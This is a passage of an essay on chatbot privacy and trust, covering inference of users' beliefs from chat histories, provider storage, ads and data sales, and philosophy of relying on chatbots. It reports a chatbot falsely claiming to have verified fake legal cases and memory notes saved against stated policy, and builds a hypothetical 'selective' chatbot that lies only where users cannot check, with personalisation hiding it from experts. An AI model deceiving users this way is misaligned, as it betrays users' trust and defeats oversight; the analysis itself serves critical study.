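Clues can also cancel out. If twelve independent messages favoured support and eight favoured opposition by the same factor, the estimated probability of support would be only 67 per cent. The starting odds matter too, especially for unusual beliefs. If one user in ten held the view to begin with, twenty independent messages in its favour would give 81 per cent instead of 97.

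Confident guesses should get extra weight for the same reason. A message that is four times as likely to come from a supporter as from an opponent counts as much as seven or eight messages that are each 1.2 times as likely. If Ruth once wrote that her landlord had no right to charge so much, that sentence could outweigh weeks of neutral questions. This fits Lee and colleagues' finding that a person's few most telling texts were as useful as all of them together. The model's confidence scores are only a rough substitute for these ratios because the model rates its own confidence.

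### What real chat histories reveal

Several studies have tested inference on people's own chatbot conversations. They suggest that beliefs are harder to infer than basic facts about a person.

Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. Before any filtering, about a third of the messages contained personal information, but only about one in 200 revealed political views. The researchers then removed the messages in which Llama-3.3-70B detected explicit self-description, and used the same model to infer facts about each user from the rest. It scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age group. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 0.26, 0.52 and 0.23. When the model settled on the right country or gender, it had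 typically done so within the first 5 per cent of the history.

For 212 of the Indian participants, the researchers also tested whether the model could infer religion and voting preference. It scored 0.71 on religion, but about four-fifths of Indians are Hindu, and if the participants had the same make-up, a model that always answered "Hindu" would also score 0.71. On voting preference it scored 0.52, the lowest of the six attributes it tried to infer from these participants' chats. Indian voters choose among more than two parties, so this score isn't equivalent to a coin toss. The model still inferred voting preference better from ChatGPT histories than from the same people's Google searches (0.46), YouTube searches (0.43) or YouTube viewing (0.29).

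American students' politics were somewhat easier to infer. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 students use a chatbot for their everyday questions for two weeks, sending 90 messages each on average. Two models then read each student's conversation and wrote a paragraph guessing the student's political views. GPT 4.1 Mini's paragraph was somewhat accurate according to 71 per cent of the students, and Claude Sonnet 4's according to 45 per cent. Both models read the same conversations, so what a provider can learn depends on its model as well as its records. The models described personality better than politics, and more often declined to guess at politics. The ratings may overstate the models' accuracy, because people readily recognise themselves in vague descriptions.

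The evidence on personality is mixed too. Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026), in *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, trained small text classifiers on 62,090 chats from 668 ChatGPT users to sort people into three levels of each trait. The classifiers did better than chance in several cases but not all. For extraversion, in chats about relationships and personal reflection, the relative improvement was 44 per cent, which would mean being right a little under half the time if the baseline were one in three. Desmarais (2026), in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds*, reports that the best accuracy in the study was 61 per cent and that longer histories gave better results. How people use a chatbot may also be informative. Among 168 users in *Do Attachment Styles Shape ChatGPT Usage?* (2026), those who were more anxious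 about close relationships depended on ChatGPT more and engaged with it more emotionally.

Fewer studies have tried to infer values. In *AI and My Values* (2026), a chatbot inferred the values of 20 people from weeks of casual conversation, but the study focused mainly on how the participants judged the results. *Values in the Wild* (2025), Anthropic's study of conversations with Claude, extracted only the values that users had stated. To protect privacy, the researchers told the model not to infer values from users' choices, but a provider could instruct a model to do so.

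Six months of conversation contain far more clues about a person than one evening does, even if the person discloses information at a constant rate. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) analysed 825,000 interactions from 300 people and found that they disclosed more kinds of personal information, and did so more often, as time went on. Zaman and Garimella found a steadier pattern, with 52 per cent of the average participant's disclosures falling in the first half of the history.

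### When the profile is wrong

Ruth translates manuals, so many of her questions concern other people's business. Suppose she spends a week on a client's manual for a hunting rifle and asks thirty questions about cartridges and safety catches. She asks them all because of that one job, so they are not independent evidence of her beliefs. If an analyst treated them as independent, and each as 1.2 times as likely to come from an opponent of gun control as from a supporter, the analyst would move from even odds to 237 to 1, or 99.6 per cent, that Ruth opposes gun control.

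Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, documented mistakes of this sort. They built a tool that extracts facts from a person's ChatGPT history, draws conclusions from them, and gives each conclusion a confidence score. Eighteen regular users judged 215 conclusions about themselves. They rated 77 per cent accurate, and about 10 per cent were both inaccurate and uncomfortable to read. Participants had picked half of the conclusions because they stood out, and the tool had picked the rest for their sensitivity, so the sample was not random. One participant had pasted in the description of a job they were applying for, and the tool treated a detail in it as a fact about the applicant. It inferred a habit from another participant's single request, and that participant wanted to reply, "I only asked you one time." It attached somebody else's name to a third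 participant.

Chat histories often contain other people's words and concerns. In Zu's data, a quarter of the political messages asked for help with writing or with processing a document, and such text may express the views of a client, an employer or a character in a novel. People also ask about religions they don't intend to join, or about a friend's illness. Yet Zaman and Garimella assume in one of their prompts that users' questions are about themselves. That is a reasonable starting assumption for most health questions, but a poor one when the user is a translator, a nurse or a journalist.

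More data will correct some of these mistakes. After the rifle, Ruth may translate manuals for a pressure cooker and a dental drill, and the range of subjects will suggest that she is translating for work. Stereotypes are harder to correct this way. Zaman and Garimella's model labelled 165 of the 360 women in its sample as men, and its explanations tended to cite technical subjects as a sign of a male user. It also placed about half the Pakistani participants in the wrong country, often the United States or Britain, and put none of the 59 people aged 45 or over in the right age group. A woman who writes software will send more technical questions every week, and if a model counts each one as evidence that she is a man, the probability it assigns to that mistake will keep rising. In terms of Bayes' rule, the model multiplies the odds by 1.2 for each question when the correct factor may be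 close to 1. Twenty such questions would still raise the probability that she is a man to 97 per cent, even if they contained no information about her gender.

The way researchers prompt a model can also produce false confidence. The prompts in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025) require a score for every trait, even when the conversation reveals nothing about it. Jain and colleagues let their models abstain, and the models often did when the conversations contained little about politics. A provider that built profiles could also allow abstention, but it would then have fewer profiles to use in selling advertising, which gives it some reason to prefer a guess.

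An inaccurate profile can still be worth using. A campaign that identifies supporters with 81 per cent accuracy and writes to 100,000 of them will send about 19,000 messages to the wrong people, and it may accept that. But such mistakes can harm the people misjudged. Zaman and Garimella warn that advertising systems could use inferences like these to decide who sees offers of credit, jobs or housing. A woman the system identifies as a man, or a Nigerian it locates in Britain, may never learn why certain offers did not appear. Where a government punishes people for their religion or politics, a mistaken label could endanger someone for a belief she does not hold. She would have trouble disputing the label because she did ask the questions in the record.

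## What providers store and may do with it

Inferences like these depend on a stored record. In the second week of October, Ruth asks the chatbot which of the two candidates would make it harder for someone with her heart condition to change insurer. Her question links the election to her diagnosis and her worry about money. Several copies of it soon exist.

The provider stores the user's question and the answer in her account, usually with the time, her device and her internet address, which shows roughly where she is. In *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (2026), the law professor Theodore Christakis also lists uploaded files, voice recordings, memory notes and the labels that safety software attaches to a conversation among the stored data. Most users want some of this storage because it lets them reopen a chat weeks later and continue it.

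Ruth asked her tax question through a software firm's product. The firm has a record of it, and the provider whose model wrote the reply may have one too. The contract between the two companies governs what the provider may do with the data, and providers typically don't train on business customers' data unless the customer agrees. The rules below apply to people who use a provider's own app.

### Notes that the chatbot keeps

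ChatGPT may also write a memory note about Ruth, such as "has a heart condition and worries about changing insurer". *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 such notes in data donated by 80 regular ChatGPT users, mostly in Europe and the United States. The users had obtained copies of their data through the right of access in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Each had used ChatGPT for at least 90 days and held at least 100 conversations. When ChatGPT saves a memory, it calls an internal tool, and the call leaves a trace in the exported file. The researchers matched each trace to the message that had prompted it. Sixty-five of the 80 users had notes.

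Users had asked ChatGPT for very few of these notes. The researchers searched the messages for words such as "remember", "save" and "note that", and found a request behind 84 notes, or 4 per cent. The search words listed in the paper are English, while 30 of the 65 people wrote mainly in other languages, so the search may have missed some requests.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, did most of the sorting by content. It found personal data as the GDPR defines it in 28 per cent of the notes, and psychological information in 52 per cent. Nearly three-quarters of the psychological notes concerned what people wanted. Only 11 per cent of the psychological notes recorded beliefs, which the study defined broadly enough to include values and people's ideas of themselves. These made up about 6 per cent of all the notes, or on average fewer than two for each person who had any notes.

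The paper's example of a belief is a note that a user relied heavily on ChatGPT's advice because they had little money and little immediate access to doctors. ChatGPT had recorded both the user's epistemic dependence on it and why they would struggle to check its answers.

The personal-data figure is less certain than the psychological one. On a sample of 100 English notes, GPT-4o agreed with the human labels on personal data 74 per cent of the time on average, while the two humans agreed with each other 88 per cent of the time. On the psychological categories, the model and the humans agreed 93 per cent of the time. The GDPR defines personal data as any information about an identifiable person, which would arguably cover almost every note in a named account, so the 28 per cent is better read as the share of notes containing something obviously identifying, such as a name or an occupation.

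OpenAI's stated policy was that ChatGPT would not save sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user asked it to. Yet 35 per cent of participants had health information in their notes. Ruth might be glad of such a note when she asks about running, but under that policy ChatGPT should have saved it only if she asked.

Dash and colleagues also report that 84 per cent of the notes were grounded directly in what users had said. They measured this by the proportion of a note's words that also appear in the user's history, which includes earlier notes, so a mistaken note can make a later one look well supported. When they compared notes only with the user's messages in the same conversation, the overlap was 63 per cent. They also had GPT-4o, which could not see files that users had uploaded, judge whether each note followed from the history. It rated 77 per cent as stated or paraphrased,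 14 per cent as logical inferences, and 9 per cent as weakly supported or unsupported.

In one weakly supported note, ChatGPT concluded that a user liked Nirvana because the user had asked for similar bands. That guess is harmless and probably right. If ChatGPT made the same inference from Ruth's questions about one candidate's health plan, it would conclude that she supports the candidate.

ChatGPT's notes cover only part of the conversation record. Even in conversations that produced notes, it made one for only about one message in eleven. When researchers trained other models to imitate its note-taking and ran them on every message, the share of notes with sensitive information rose to between 32 and 35 per cent, and the notes covered much that ChatGPT's own had left out. So if a user deletes a note but keeps the conversation, the provider could easily produce the note again.

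### Training and human review

Providers also use conversations to improve their models. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, read the privacy policies of six American developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six appeared to train on users' chats by default. Some kept chats indefinitely, and four appeared to include children's chats in training. OpenAI's rules were spread across at least six documents.

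Christakis compared five services in February 2026, using their policies, help pages and settings screens. Neither study checked what the companies do inside their systems. The table gives the rules as of 23 February 2026.

| Service | Trains on chats by default | Effect of opting out | How long the company may keep reviewed or flagged chats | Ads in the chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | User keeps chat history | No separate period stated | US test on the free and Go plans |
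| Gemini | Yes | New chats no longer stay in the history | Reviewed chats: 3 years | None |
| Claude | Yes, since September 2025 | User keeps chat history; storage limit falls from 5 years to 30 days | Flagged chats: 2 years | None |
| Grok | Yes | User keeps access | No separate period stated | None, but Elon Musk has announced plans |
| DeepSeek | Unclear; the policy allows training | Unclear | No period stated | None mentioned |

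Opting out did not always keep a user's conversations from being used. In ChatGPT and Grok, clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down allowed the company to train on the whole conversation, even if the user had opted out. Gemini users could stop training on their ordinary chats only if they stopped saving new ones, so someone who returned to the same health conversation every week had a strong reason to leave training on. Anthropic could still use conversations to improve its safety software if that software had flagged them.

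Training probably exposes Ruth's beliefs less than storage does. Models can memorise text, and Christakis cites researchers who got Gemini 2.5 to reproduce 77 per cent of the first Harry Potter novel. But an outsider who can prompt a model with the opening words of a famous book would not know how Ruth's conversation begins. Christakis found few documented cases of a mainstream chatbot repeating identifiable private chats to other people.

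All five companies reserve the right to let human reviewers read conversations, for purposes such as improving the model or investigating misuse. Google warns Gemini users on its privacy page not to enter anything they would not want a reviewer to see. The other companies disclose human review mainly in policies and help pages. Google and Anthropic separate a chat from the user's account before anyone reviews it, but this does little to protect a user who has pasted in a doctor's letter with their name at the top. Users usually cannot find out whether a reviewer has read a particular chat.

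### Advertising in the conversation

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026, for adults in the United States on its free and Go plans. The ads appear below the answers. Personalisation was on by default, so OpenAI could choose ads using a person's past chats and memory notes as well as the current conversation. Users could switch personalisation off or pay for a plan without ads. The test soon grew into a substantial business.

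OpenAI said that ads would not influence ChatGPT's answers and that advertisers would receive only aggregate figures. OpenAI would do the matching, so an insurer could reach people like Ruth without seeing her chats. OpenAI also excluded ads from conversations about health and politics, so none should appear under her question about the candidates. But Christakis found no clear commitment that OpenAI would leave sensitive information out of the profile it uses to choose ads in other conversations, so what Ruth wrote about her heart might affect which ad she sees when she asks about curtains.

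Other companies have used the absence of ads as a selling point. Anthropic promised in February 2026 that Claude would remain ad-free, and said it would explain why if it ever had to reconsider. The head of Google DeepMind said in January that there were "no plans whatsoever" for ads in Gemini, although the trade magazine *Adweek* had reported a month earlier that Google was telling advertisers to expect them in 2026.

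Such statements can quickly become outdated. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called advertising "a last resort" in May 2024, and the company announced its advertising test twenty months later. Anthropic did not train on ordinary users' chats until September 2025, and its earlier policy had attracted people who cared about privacy. Both companies announced the changes, but a user who had chosen a chatbot for its rules would still have had to notice the announcement and find the new setting.

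### What users think deletion does

Many users misunderstand the controls they already have. *Hoovered up as a data point* (Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 211 people in the UK who used chatbots at least once a month. It showed them a mock-up of a settings screen and asked what opting out of training would most likely do. Of these, 54 per cent correctly said that the company would stop training on their future data but the model would keep what it had already learned. Another 36 per cent thought opting out would remove what the model had learned from them, and 10 per cent thought the company would keep using their data anyway.

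Users made similar mistakes about deletion. About three-quarters expected a deleted chat history to disappear immediately and permanently, but OpenAI normally kept deleted chats for 30 days. Forty-three per cent thought that within days the model would lose what it had learned from them. To guarantee that, a company would have to retrain the model from scratch without their data, which is too expensive for every request.

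Only 15 of the 211 participants had opted out of training, although 61 knew that they could. The most common precaution was deleting chat history, which 66 had done, but people widely misunderstood it. The participants were better educated than the public (70 per cent had a degree), so other users may know less.

They were also much more protective of some kinds of information than others. When asked to assume that the information was relevant to their task, 93 per cent said they were not at all willing to share bank details with a chatbot, but only 17 per cent said the same of their religion or political affiliation. The survey cannot show whether participants didn't think of their beliefs as something a company could use or didn't mind if it did.

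A user who is unsure, such as Ruth, might ask the chatbot itself, but she would then be relying on the provider's product for information about the provider. Christakis asked all five services how likely it was that unpublished academic ideas from a chat would reach other users. Each first called the risk very low or negligible, then recommended precautions such as opting out, using private modes or leaving out the best ideas. He did not treat these replies as evidence of what the companies do, since chatbots make mistakes about themselves too.

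If she deletes the October conversation, it disappears from her screen, and on ChatGPT or Claude it should leave the company's servers within about 30 days, with some exceptions. Memory notes are stored separately, so she would need to check for those too. If she had used Gemini and a reviewer had already read the chat, Google could keep the reviewer's copy for up to three years. If she had used Claude and Anthropic's safety software had flagged the chat, the company could keep the text for up to two years and the software's score for up to seven. A legal demand can also require a company to keep a chat that the user has asked it to delete.

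### Leaks, police and courts

Some leaks start when users choose a feature without understanding it. King and colleagues report that OpenAI let search engines list chats that users had shared by link, until a public backlash led it to remove the feature. They found that Amazon also let search engines list shared chats from its Nova chatbot, with the user's name removed. The second part of Christakis's *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (2026) describes other incidents involving unprotected databases and stolen login details. A single break-in can expose more conversations when a company keeps them for longer.

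Companies may also send a conversation to the police on their own initiative. Automated classifiers pick out alarming chats, and staff review some of them. Christakis discusses three episodes that drew attention to the practice, including mass shootings at Tumbler Ridge in Canada and at Florida State University. They show why a provider might want to act early. But the criteria, the number of referrals and the error rate are almost entirely secret, so outsiders cannot tell how often a provider reports someone who poses no danger. For example, Ruth's thirty questions about cartridges and safety catches came from a client's manual, but someone who saw only the questions might not realise that.

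Governments can demand chats as they can other stored communications. Stanford CIS (2026), a law and technology centre, argues that both prompts and replies count as the "contents" of communications under American law, which protects contents more strongly than details such as a subscriber's name. The US government seems to agree, judging by a warrant it served on OpenAI. EFF, a digital rights group, argues that the authorities should always need a warrant for chat logs. Christakis expects investigators to start asking providers for everyone who typed a particular prompt, which would identify people by a question they asked and perhaps by the belief it suggests.

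Private parties in a lawsuit can obtain conversations too. In December 2025 a federal court in Manhattan ordered OpenAI to give 20 million ChatGPT conversations to the other side in a copyright case. Within three months the other side was demanding more than 100 million, with identifying details removed. Nearly all came from people who had nothing to do with the dispute. Removing names and account numbers gives them some protection, but a conversation may still identify someone by mentioning a rare illness, a small town and an employer.

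People involved in a case have less protection, because their opponents know whose words they are reading. A defendant in New York asked a chatbot to prepare reports on his defence strategy and the charges he expected. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Think Before You Chat* (2026), Judge Rakoff rejected his argument that legal privilege protected about 31 documents recording these exchanges. Courts have since disagreed on the related question of whether people lose the protection for their own legal preparation by using an AI tool. The same rules could affect Ruth if she argued with an insurer about when she first knew of her heart condition, since her questions from May are dated.

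Such cases still seem rare. *The Washington Post* found chatbot logs in 12 court cases over two years, according to Malwarebytes' *Your AI chats could be used in court* (2026). Reporters will have missed some, particularly divorce and employment disputes that attract no attention, but 12 is tiny compared with the number of people who use chatbots. A court is unlikely to read most users' conversations, though users whose conversations are read may have a great deal to lose.

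### The sale of Character.AI

A company that goes bankrupt may have to sell what it owns, including its users' conversations. Character.AI let people talk to invented characters, often for weeks or months, and stored every exchange on its servers, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). The company filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. The court approved auction rules on 4 November, according to the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026).

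Attorneys general from 39 states and the District of Columbia had already set nine conditions for any transfer of user data, but Character.ai's 48-page draft contract contained none of them, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*. In mid-November, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC agreed to pay $10 million. Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* that the deal depended on a court order allowing Character.ai to hand over the chats without asking users again, and that the privacy promises would end once the sale closed.

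In late November, 42 attorneys general asked the court to stop the sale of the chats. Constantin (2026), in *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say*, lists what they said was on offer:

- conversations from more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of which belonged to minors
- users' profiles and internet addresses
- risk scores that the company had given to users it had flagged

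In some of the conversations, users had described self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts to "therapist" and "physician" characters. The states pointed out that the company had promised in its privacy policy, "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". They also said that the contract would not require the buyer to follow that policy or honour requests to delete data.

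Smirks and Pangs had existed for one day when Character.AI chose its bid as the starting point for the auction. The company later disclosed that a New York investment firm, Octave Advisors, was behind it. Users who read the privacy policy carefully in 2025 could not have considered whether to trust this buyer, because it didn't exist yet.

On 2 December the company named Smirks and Pangs the winner, with a bid of more than $32 million in cash and other consideration (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). Disney bid another $20 million, mainly for a licence to some of the company's technology. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that the main deal covered the app, the models and the user accounts. HWSW's *A gyerekek adatain kívül mindent kiárusított a Character.AI*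 (2026) reports that the sale excluded children's data, so the states had apparently won some protection for minors. The deal still needed court approval, and Faisal's *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (2026) lists the hearing for 7 and 8 December.

All five companies in Christakis's comparison make some form of promise not to sell users' data. He considers these promises genuine, and they rule out an ordinary sale to a data broker. Character.AI had also made such a promise, but it still put users' conversations up for auction after it ran out of money. The cash part of the winning bid was about $1.30 per adult American account, and that price also included the brand, apps and models.

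## What users must trust a provider to do

Character.AI's users relied on the company's servers to work, and trusted the company to keep its promise not to sell their conversations. The philosopher Annette Baier distinguished reliance from trust in 1986. *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* (Koskinen, 2023) explains that a thing can disappoint people who rely on it, but only someone responsible for their own choices can betray people's trust. Ruth's kettle disappoints her if it breaks, but a friend who repeats her secrets betrays her. On this view, Ruth can trust the people who run her provider, and perhaps the company itself, but she can only rely on the model.

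Some philosophers use "trust" more loosely. C. Thi Nguyen applies it to any unquestioning attitude, so a climber can trust a rope. By October Ruth has this attitude toward her chatbot. But a climber who never thinks about the rope is justified in relying on it only if somebody made it properly. Koskinen therefore distinguishes feeling trust from being justified in relying on something.

Ruth has to trust that her provider's answers are competent and honest, and that the provider will not use what it learns about her against her. A provider could meet either condition without meeting the other. For example, it could give excellent medical answers but sell the record of her questions.

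### Judging a chatbot like any other source

In *On trusting chatbots* (2025), P.D. Magnus asks whether chatbots deserve even the modest trust he places in a shop's website when it lists a product as out of stock. He goes through five ways people judge what they read online and finds that all of them work badly with chatbots.

People often accept a claim because it comes from an authority. Magnus denies that a chatbot could be an authority, because it models only what people write and not the world they write about. In an apparent counterexample, researchers trained a language model on records of the board game Othello and found that it had formed an internal representation of the board. Magnus replies that a chatbot learns about Othello games along with everything else, including Shakespeare's play. This reply is the weakest part of his case, because a model that has learned other things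 may still represent the board. Ruth also mainly needs to know how often the chatbot's answers are right.

His argument about style is more convincing. People who can talk like a cardiologist have usually learned some cardiology, so their fluency is some evidence of knowledge, but a chatbot can write like one whether or not the content is correct.

Ruth can use plausibility to reject absurd answers, but it gives her less reason to accept sensible ones. If a sincere person states something plausible as fact, that may be reason enough to believe it. Magnus objects that a chatbot gives no warning when it is guessing. Newer models sometimes give one, but Marchal and colleagues reported in 2026 that models still often confuse established fact with inference, opinion and speculation, and tend to be overconfident.

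Ruth could also test the chatbot on things she already knows, and trust it on the rest if it gets those right. Magnus calls this calibration. It works with ordinary sources because it would be a coincidence if a source's knowledge ended exactly where the reader's did. It worked badly when he tried it on ChatGPT. When he asked about the "James–Rudner–Douglas thesis", a label found in only a handful of philosophy papers, ChatGPT replied that it had no information. When he asked about a well-known related argument beforehand, it could describe that argument well and then produce several paragraphs about the thesis, many of them terrible. A reader who knew only the better-known argument would have gained confidence in ChatGPT just before it gave bad answers about the thesis.

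The remaining method is to consult several sources. Magnus thinks that asking several chatbots, or one chatbot several times, is little better than asking once. In 2023, for example, a lawyer asked ChatGPT whether the court cases it had given him were real. It replied that it had confirmed them in legal databases, which it had no way of consulting, and a judge fined him and a colleague for citing cases that did not exist. Magnus also asks why people would use the chatbot if they are going to consult more traditional sources as well. Ruth could answer that it explains what her doctor said and helps her decide what to ask the pharmacist.

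*A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models* (Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues, 2024) uses examples from ChatGPT 3.5. In one, from March 2023, the chatbot said that Leonardo painted the Mona Lisa in 1802. Current models seldom fail on such questions, and many search the web before they answer. This makes it more tempting for users to calibrate their trust in a chatbot by its past answers, but no safer, because they have fewer chances to discover where it fails if it gets every easy question right.

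### Depending on something nobody fully understands

Koskinen writes about AI in scientific research, but the problem she raises also applies to chatbots. On a view that goes back to Hardwig, scientists can responsibly use results they could not check because they trust their colleagues to be honest and careful, and because training, peer review and written records set limits on that trust. They treat instruments the same way. A biologist who does not understand her microscope can trust its designers, who understand it and can be held responsible for it.

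Machine learning breaks this chain. Koskinen uses Paul Humphreys's idea of essential epistemic opacity. A process is opaque in this sense if the limits of human minds prevent people from ever knowing everything relevant about how it reaches its results. In one experiment, researchers put a small printed patch of psychedelic colours in front of a camera. Image classifiers then labelled the picture a toaster, whatever else was in it, and nobody is entirely sure why. Since no one fully understands such a system, no one can take full and informed responsibility for what it produces, and the scientists who use it rely on it blindly.

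Ruth is in a similar position when the chatbot tells her that she can safely go running. No engineer at the provider could say exactly why the model wrote that, but people there decided how cautious it should be about exercise and heart conditions. Too much caution would keep healthy people from running, and too little would put others at risk. As Koskinen points out, research also involves such value judgements, and people who depend on the results have to trust someone to make those judgements acceptably. People also write the model's hidden instructions. So even if a provider cannot explain each of the model's mistakes, it can answer for how it tested the model, what it instructed the model to do, and any decision to slant the answers.

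### Schneider's conditions for a justified belief

Susan Schneider, in *Chatbot Epistemology* (2025), asks what would justify a belief someone got from a chatbot. Justification separates knowledge from a lucky guess. In her example, a deluded person sends a friend to a coffee house he has made up on Union Street, and a real one happens to have opened there the day before. The belief that a coffee house is there is true only by luck, so it isn't knowledge.

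Philosophers disagree about what justification requires. Reliabilists think a belief is justified if it comes from a process that reliably produces true beliefs, even if the believer doesn't understand the process. Most people know nothing about how their eyes work and can still know that there is a cup in front of them. Internalists think the believer must have access to what justifies the belief. Schneider considers both important for chatbots. On the internalist side, she credits Steven Gubka with four conditions. Users must be able to tell, or at least be confident that knowledgeable experts can tell:

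1. how the system generated the answer
2. where the "reasons" behind the answer came from
3. that the system was secure from tampering
4. how to trace what went wrong when an answer is incorrect.

Ruth cannot tell any of these things herself. Schneider doubts that Ruth can defer to experts either, because companies disclose little about their models and may discourage their own researchers from publicising defects. Even researchers with full access understand only part of what happens inside a model. Schneider cites a 2025 study in which Anthropic traced some of the workings of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The steps the model used to solve a simple sum differed from those in its explanation. The tracing method captured only a fraction of the computation and took hours of work for prompts of a few dozen words.

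The first condition seems too strict. Neither Ruth nor any expert could say in detail how a cardiologist's brain recognises an odd heartbeat, yet Ruth's belief in her diagnosis seems justified. Protection against tampering and a way to trace errors are more reasonable requirements, and hospitals try to provide both for their doctors' work.

Schneider also argues that evidence of reliability can become outdated. Suppose experts find a model reliable in May. If the provider then changes the model's parameters, the numbers set in training that determine its responses, the result is strictly speaking a different system, even if the name stays the same. The May findings do not extend to the new system without further study. She calls this the challenge of diachronic justification.

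A small update rarely changes everything, so a good result in May is still some evidence of how the system will perform in October. But Ruth cannot see how big an update was, and testers would need to repeat their work after changes to the hidden instructions as well.

Most of Schneider's evidence concerns models available in August 2024. She concluded that chatbots were not reliable enough to satisfy a reliabilist, mainly because they made things up ("hallucinated") and because nobody understood how they worked. The second reason does not support her conclusion, since reliabilists accept that an opaque process can be reliable, as eyesight is. The first reason is weaker than it was. For example, she complained that GPT-4 added citations to an answer it had already written, whereas Marchal and colleagues describe research systems that compare several sources and change course when the sources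 conflict. Her general verdict on reliability is therefore out of date, even though Marchal and colleagues also report that models still hallucinate and often misjudge the limits of their own knowledge. Her argument for retesting does not depend on how many errors models made in 2024.

### Is reliability enough?

Some philosophers would say that Ruth needs no insight into the system. Koskinen discusses Juan Durán and Nico Formanek, who argue that scientists may rely on an opaque computer simulation if they can show that it consistently gives reliable results. They can show this by validating its results, checking that the results are robust, looking at its past successes and failures, and drawing on expert knowledge. Medicine offers some support for this view, since doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked.

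Koskinen agrees that this describes what scientists do, but objects that it leaves out responsibility. Chatbots also differ from aspirin, because the manufacturer cannot change the tablets already in Ruth's cupboard and everyone who buys a packet gets the same drug. Evidence about a chatbot's reliability helps Ruth only if the testers examined the system as she uses it, on the subjects she asks about.

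Average accuracy also doesn't show her which answers are wrong. Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, therefore add three conditions for what they call warranted reliance:

- *Epistemic humility.* The system shows when an answer is uncertain or outside its competence and what to do about it, and goes on doing so when the user presses for confirmation.
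- *Epistemic access.* The user can see what evidence supports a claim and why the system chose it, and can challenge the answer.
- *Resistance to epistemic injustice.* The system takes the knowledge and experience of users and affected communities seriously.

They treat each condition as necessary, so a chatbot that hides its evidence cannot make up for it by being especially modest. If Ruth reported that coffee brought on her extra heartbeats and the chatbot dismissed her report because most patients notice no effect, it would arguably fail the last condition, even if it was right about most patients.

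Marchal and colleagues propose a similar list: a trustworthy system has demonstrated its competence, behaves honestly and humbly, and gives falsifiable answers, meaning answers set out so that someone could show them to be wrong. Asked about the ballot measure, such a chatbot would name the studies it had used, explain how it had weighed conflicting findings, and state what evidence would change its conclusion. This account would also have to be accurate, and they warn that the reasoning a model displays can be a plausible story about an answer it reached in some other way.

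Both frameworks set standards for systems to meet, but Karnatak and colleagues offer no tested way of scoring a chatbot against theirs. A dishonest provider could also imitate some of the required behaviour. For example, its chatbot could admit uncertainty about small points and cite real studies while leaving out the one that mattered.

### What a spotless record cannot show

Magnus's remark about coincidence leads to a stronger argument that he does not make. Calibration assumes that a source's errors are unrelated to what the reader can check. Suppose they are related. Imagine an honest chatbot that, for simplicity, makes no mistakes, and a selective one that gives true answers wherever Ruth can check and some false answers where she cannot.

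1. Ruth can judge a chatbot's record only by the answers she has checked.
2. On those answers, the honest chatbot and the selective one are both always right.
3. She would therefore see the same record whichever one she was using.
4. So the record gives her no reason to think that she is using the honest one.

In terms of Bayes' rule, the record is equally likely on either hypothesis, so

odds of honest to selective after checking = odds before checking × 1.

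No number of correct answers changes the odds between a good source and a bad one that would have given the same answers. Correct answers can still be evidence against other kinds of bad source. A chatbot that made random errors in one answer out of ten would have only a 12 per cent chance of getting 20 checked answers right, so 20 correct answers are fairly good evidence against random error at that rate.

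Errors could become concentrated in the answers users can't check, even if no one planned it. Magnus observes that when a chatbot stops giving an answer that people have publicly denounced, the company may have improved the chatbot in general or only fixed that answer. A company that fixed only what users complained about would gradually remove the errors they could detect and leave the rest. To mislead Ruth deliberately, a provider would need to know what she can check, and her conversations are good evidence of that.

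The selective chatbot has to predict which answers she will check, though, and she could make that difficult by choosing them at random. If one in 20 of its answers about her tablets were false and she took a random 40 to a pharmacist, she would have an 87 per cent chance of finding at least one error. She could not check its answers this way on a disputed question such as the ballot measure.

Other users can also check what Ruth cannot. Suppose 10,000 people ask the same question about a tablet, and one in 1,000 of them would recognise a false answer and say so publicly. If everyone got the same false answer, the chance that nobody would expose it would be about 1 in 22,000. This is a strong reply to the argument, because a provider that told everyone the same falsehood would have to choose one that almost nobody could detect to avoid exposure.

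But the reply assumes that everyone gets the same answer. A chatbot that personalises its answers could give pharmacists the correct one and Ruth the false one. The people able to recognise the error would then never see it, however many of them there were. Even if Ruth compared her answer with a pharmacist's, any difference could have an innocent explanation.

She could recover some of the protection by asking from a new account with no notes or asking a rival company's chatbot. Magnus's doubts about consulting several chatbots are reasonable for mistakes that they might all pick up from the same texts. The doubts apply less to deliberate deception, since a rival usually has no reason to tell the same lie. Comparing answers works less well against a slanted selection of facts, because both chatbots' statements may be true.

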